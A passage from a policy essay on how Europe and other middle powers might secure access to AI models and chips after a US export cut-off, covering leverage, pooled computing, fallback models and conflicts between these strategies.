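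During a cut-off, the customer would rely on the supplier to argue its case in Washington. This may help, since commercial pressure probably contributed to the quick end of the June restrictions, but it did not prevent them. According to Winter-Levy, Anthropic had announced less than two weeks before the order that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government then overrode the company's decision. A developer's promise of equal access therefore gives little protection against an export control unless the American government signs it too.

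Such an agreement could set terms for suspending access. Even a requirement that Washington give 30 days' notice before restricting a model in Europe would give hospitals time to prepare replacements. American negotiators would surely insist on an exception for emergencies, and Washington would probably have invoked it in June.

The Emirates have taken this strategy further than anyone, and Chatham House describes their alignment with the United States as a choice made from strength. They have reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and Joshi describes their investments in American firms and their hosting of American supercomputers as a form of geopolitical insurance. The strategy has given them more reliable access to advanced technology but made them more dependent on the United States. After the Biden administration restricted exports to the Emirates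 in 2023 over their links with Chinese companies, they reduced their use of Chinese technology and aligned their security standards with America's. Their spending did not exempt them on 12 June, when Fable 5 went offline in Abu Dhabi at the same time as in Paris.

Europe is a larger market than the Emirates, but nobody bargains on its behalf. EU customers spend €264 billion a year on mostly American technology through separate contracts. The joint purchases foreseen under CADA, roughly €300 million a year, would equal about 1% of OpenAI's current revenue, which is too little for a company to risk a fight with the White House.

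Europe's quickest grid connections may be a better thing to trade. Carnegie estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data centre one year earlier is worth over $500 million to its owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government offering a faster connection would have considerable freedom to set the terms. It could demand, for example, that the owner reserve a tenth of the chips for public services in an emergency. This clause would be more dependable than a promise of access to a model, because the machines would already be in Europe. The deal would cost little public money, though other projects in the queue would have to wait longer.

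By late 2026, Europe had secured the letters of intent on chips but no published guarantee of access to restricted models. The Commission had asked for hardware in its trade talks with Washington, while Macron and von der Leyen had asked for access to models at Évian. Europe might do better to negotiate for both at once.

### Pooling with other middle powers

Several proposals are based on the idea that countries too small to bargain alone could bargain together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no single middle power can match the United States or China, but that as a group they can preserve a real choice between the two.

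*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) sets out a more detailed design, in which a coalition would combine strong rules for AI with a small amount of shared computing power. The paper compares this computing power to a spare wheel, which lets a driver reach the next exit. If a supplier cut them off, members would move their critical work to the shared machines and keep it running there while they negotiated.

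The argument rests on a comparison of seven economies. The EU leads on five of seven ways of governing AI, such as testing systems and enforcing standards, but is weak in nine of the eleven layers needed to produce it. Taiwan is nearly the reverse, with the world's leading chip factories and minimal scores on governance. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore recommend "coordinated specialisation": the EU would contribute rules and lithography, Taiwan chipmaking, South Korea memory, and Japan and India their experience with data systems. (Tanner and colleagues rated the EU more generously, by its best member state in each layer.)

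Their model is Airbus, whose member countries built different parts of the same aircraft instead of each trying to build a whole one. They admit Airbus was unusually successful for a project of this type. They also leave open why a country would stay in the group once it had enough computing power of its own, since it could keep its machines to itself and still benefit from the group's bargaining power. As a partial remedy, they propose agreeing on binding rules, including how to settle disputes, before anyone builds anything.

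None of the five partners has a leading designer of AI chips, which is a more serious gap. The coalition could make the chips, supply their memory and print their circuits, but the designs would come from American companies. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be unlikely to join anything that looked like a challenge to Washington. A backup system built with American chips would still work in a cut-off like June's, because withdrawing a model would not disable machines already installed. It would be much less dependable in a long dispute over hardware.

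Joshi draws on an existing partnership. In February the Emirati company G42 agreed with American and Emirati partners to build a supercomputer in India. The money is Emirati, the chips are American and Indian rules govern the data. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence". India gets computing power on its own soil without financing it, and the Emirates gain a position in a huge market. Such a deal is less ambitious than coordinated specialisation and easier to start, because two governments and a few companies can do it without designing an institution.

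The arrangement also exposes India to risks from a new supplier. G42 reportedly wants to build, own and operate such facilities for many governments, and it itself depends on American chips and goodwill. García-Herrero and Dutta warn that a country can end up exchanging "one external master for another". A European government's contract should at least specify who would run the machines if G42 or a similar company had to withdraw.

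Other proposals go as far as a joint frontier model. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that Europe and other mid-sized economies would probably have enough computing power if they combined what they have and what they plan to build. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht puts the price at roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. That is about seven times what governments outside the United States and China had announced for all their AI projects. Leicht accepts that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that it could never work. The second reading seems more convincing, at least while the EU is still looking for €10 billion for its gigafactories.

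A smaller group would be easier to manage. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours trusted partnerships between countries with complementary strengths, which is close to what Canada and Germany have begun. Stanford FSI adds that members must agree on common standards for buying AI if they want to combine their purchasing power and build an alternative to the American and Chinese stacks. Otherwise, a model approved in Canada might need to be tested again in Germany, and its developer would have two small markets instead of one large one.

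Europe's best working example of joint computing is EuroHPC, which has deployed 12 supercomputers under shared rules. It shows that European governments can buy and share expensive machines. But EuroHPC was set up mainly to serve research, and a coalition would also need rules for emergencies. If one American order hit ten members, they would all want the spare machines at once, and somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a Finnish hospital or a Korean bank came first.

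### Which uses are worth securing

Allas asks which layers and uses of AI are worth paying to secure. The answer depends largely on what people could use instead. Allas lists four kinds of alternative: a similar product, another way of producing the same result, older technology, and rebuilding the missing capacity from scratch. For AI, these suggest very different amounts of spending.

| Use | Best alternative in a cut-off | What to pay for beforehand |
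| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting routine letters | An open-weight model, or staff with templates | A tested second model |
| Summarising hospital records | An open-weight model with closer checks by doctors | Reserved chips and regular practice |
| Finding flaws in critical computer systems | A weaker model and human experts | Negotiated access to the best models, as well as a fallback |
| Training frontier models | None for several years | A joint project, if several governments will finance it |

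Cybersecurity is the hardest case because how well defences work depends on what attackers have. If attackers have a better AI model and a hospital's security team doesn't, the hospital's defences become weaker, even though its AI-written summaries are as good as before.

Allas's example of Britain's F-35 fighter jets can help Europe decide which layer of AI to spend on first. Britain owns the aircraft but needs American software updates and spare parts, so without American support the fleet would deteriorate gradually. Installed chips and downloaded models are in a similar position, but a hosted model would stop working at once if American support ended. Europe should therefore spend first on replacing hosted models in essential services, and only later on the slower problem of chips.

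### Where the strategies conflict

The most obvious conflict is between buying more American AI to gain leverage and trying to depend on it less. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a responsible middle power should not give up access to frontier AI, because it will probably need the best models for at least some purposes. But spending creates leverage only for a customer who can leave. An agency that has tested a replacement and already uses it for some work can credibly threaten to buy less, while an agency that has built everything around Claude depends on how well Anthropic argues in Washington. It therefore makes sense to prepare a fallback before expanding the American contract. Even then, the two aims compete for money, since every contract that CADA's added-value points move to a European company reduces the American developers' stake in defending Europe.

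The data centre plans compete with each other for electricity. If SoftBank fills its French sites with American tenants, those tenants may use grid capacity that a gigafactory or a European cloud company needs. France can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to fast-track status, but strict conditions might drive SoftBank to another country.

Withholding ASML's machines as leverage would conflict with pooling chips. A ban that seriously hurt Nvidia would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, the partners Europe most needs for hardware. They would be unlikely to share chips with a coalition that had just threatened their factories.

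A deal with Washington could also undermine the open-weight fallback. The Emirates had to distance themselves from Chinese technology to improve their access to American chips, and the United States might ask the same of European governments that want its restricted models. An agency whose only reserve model is Chinese would then have to give it up in exchange for a promise of continued American access, and would have no fallback if that access were cut off anyway. Keeping Large 4 in reserve would avoid this problem.
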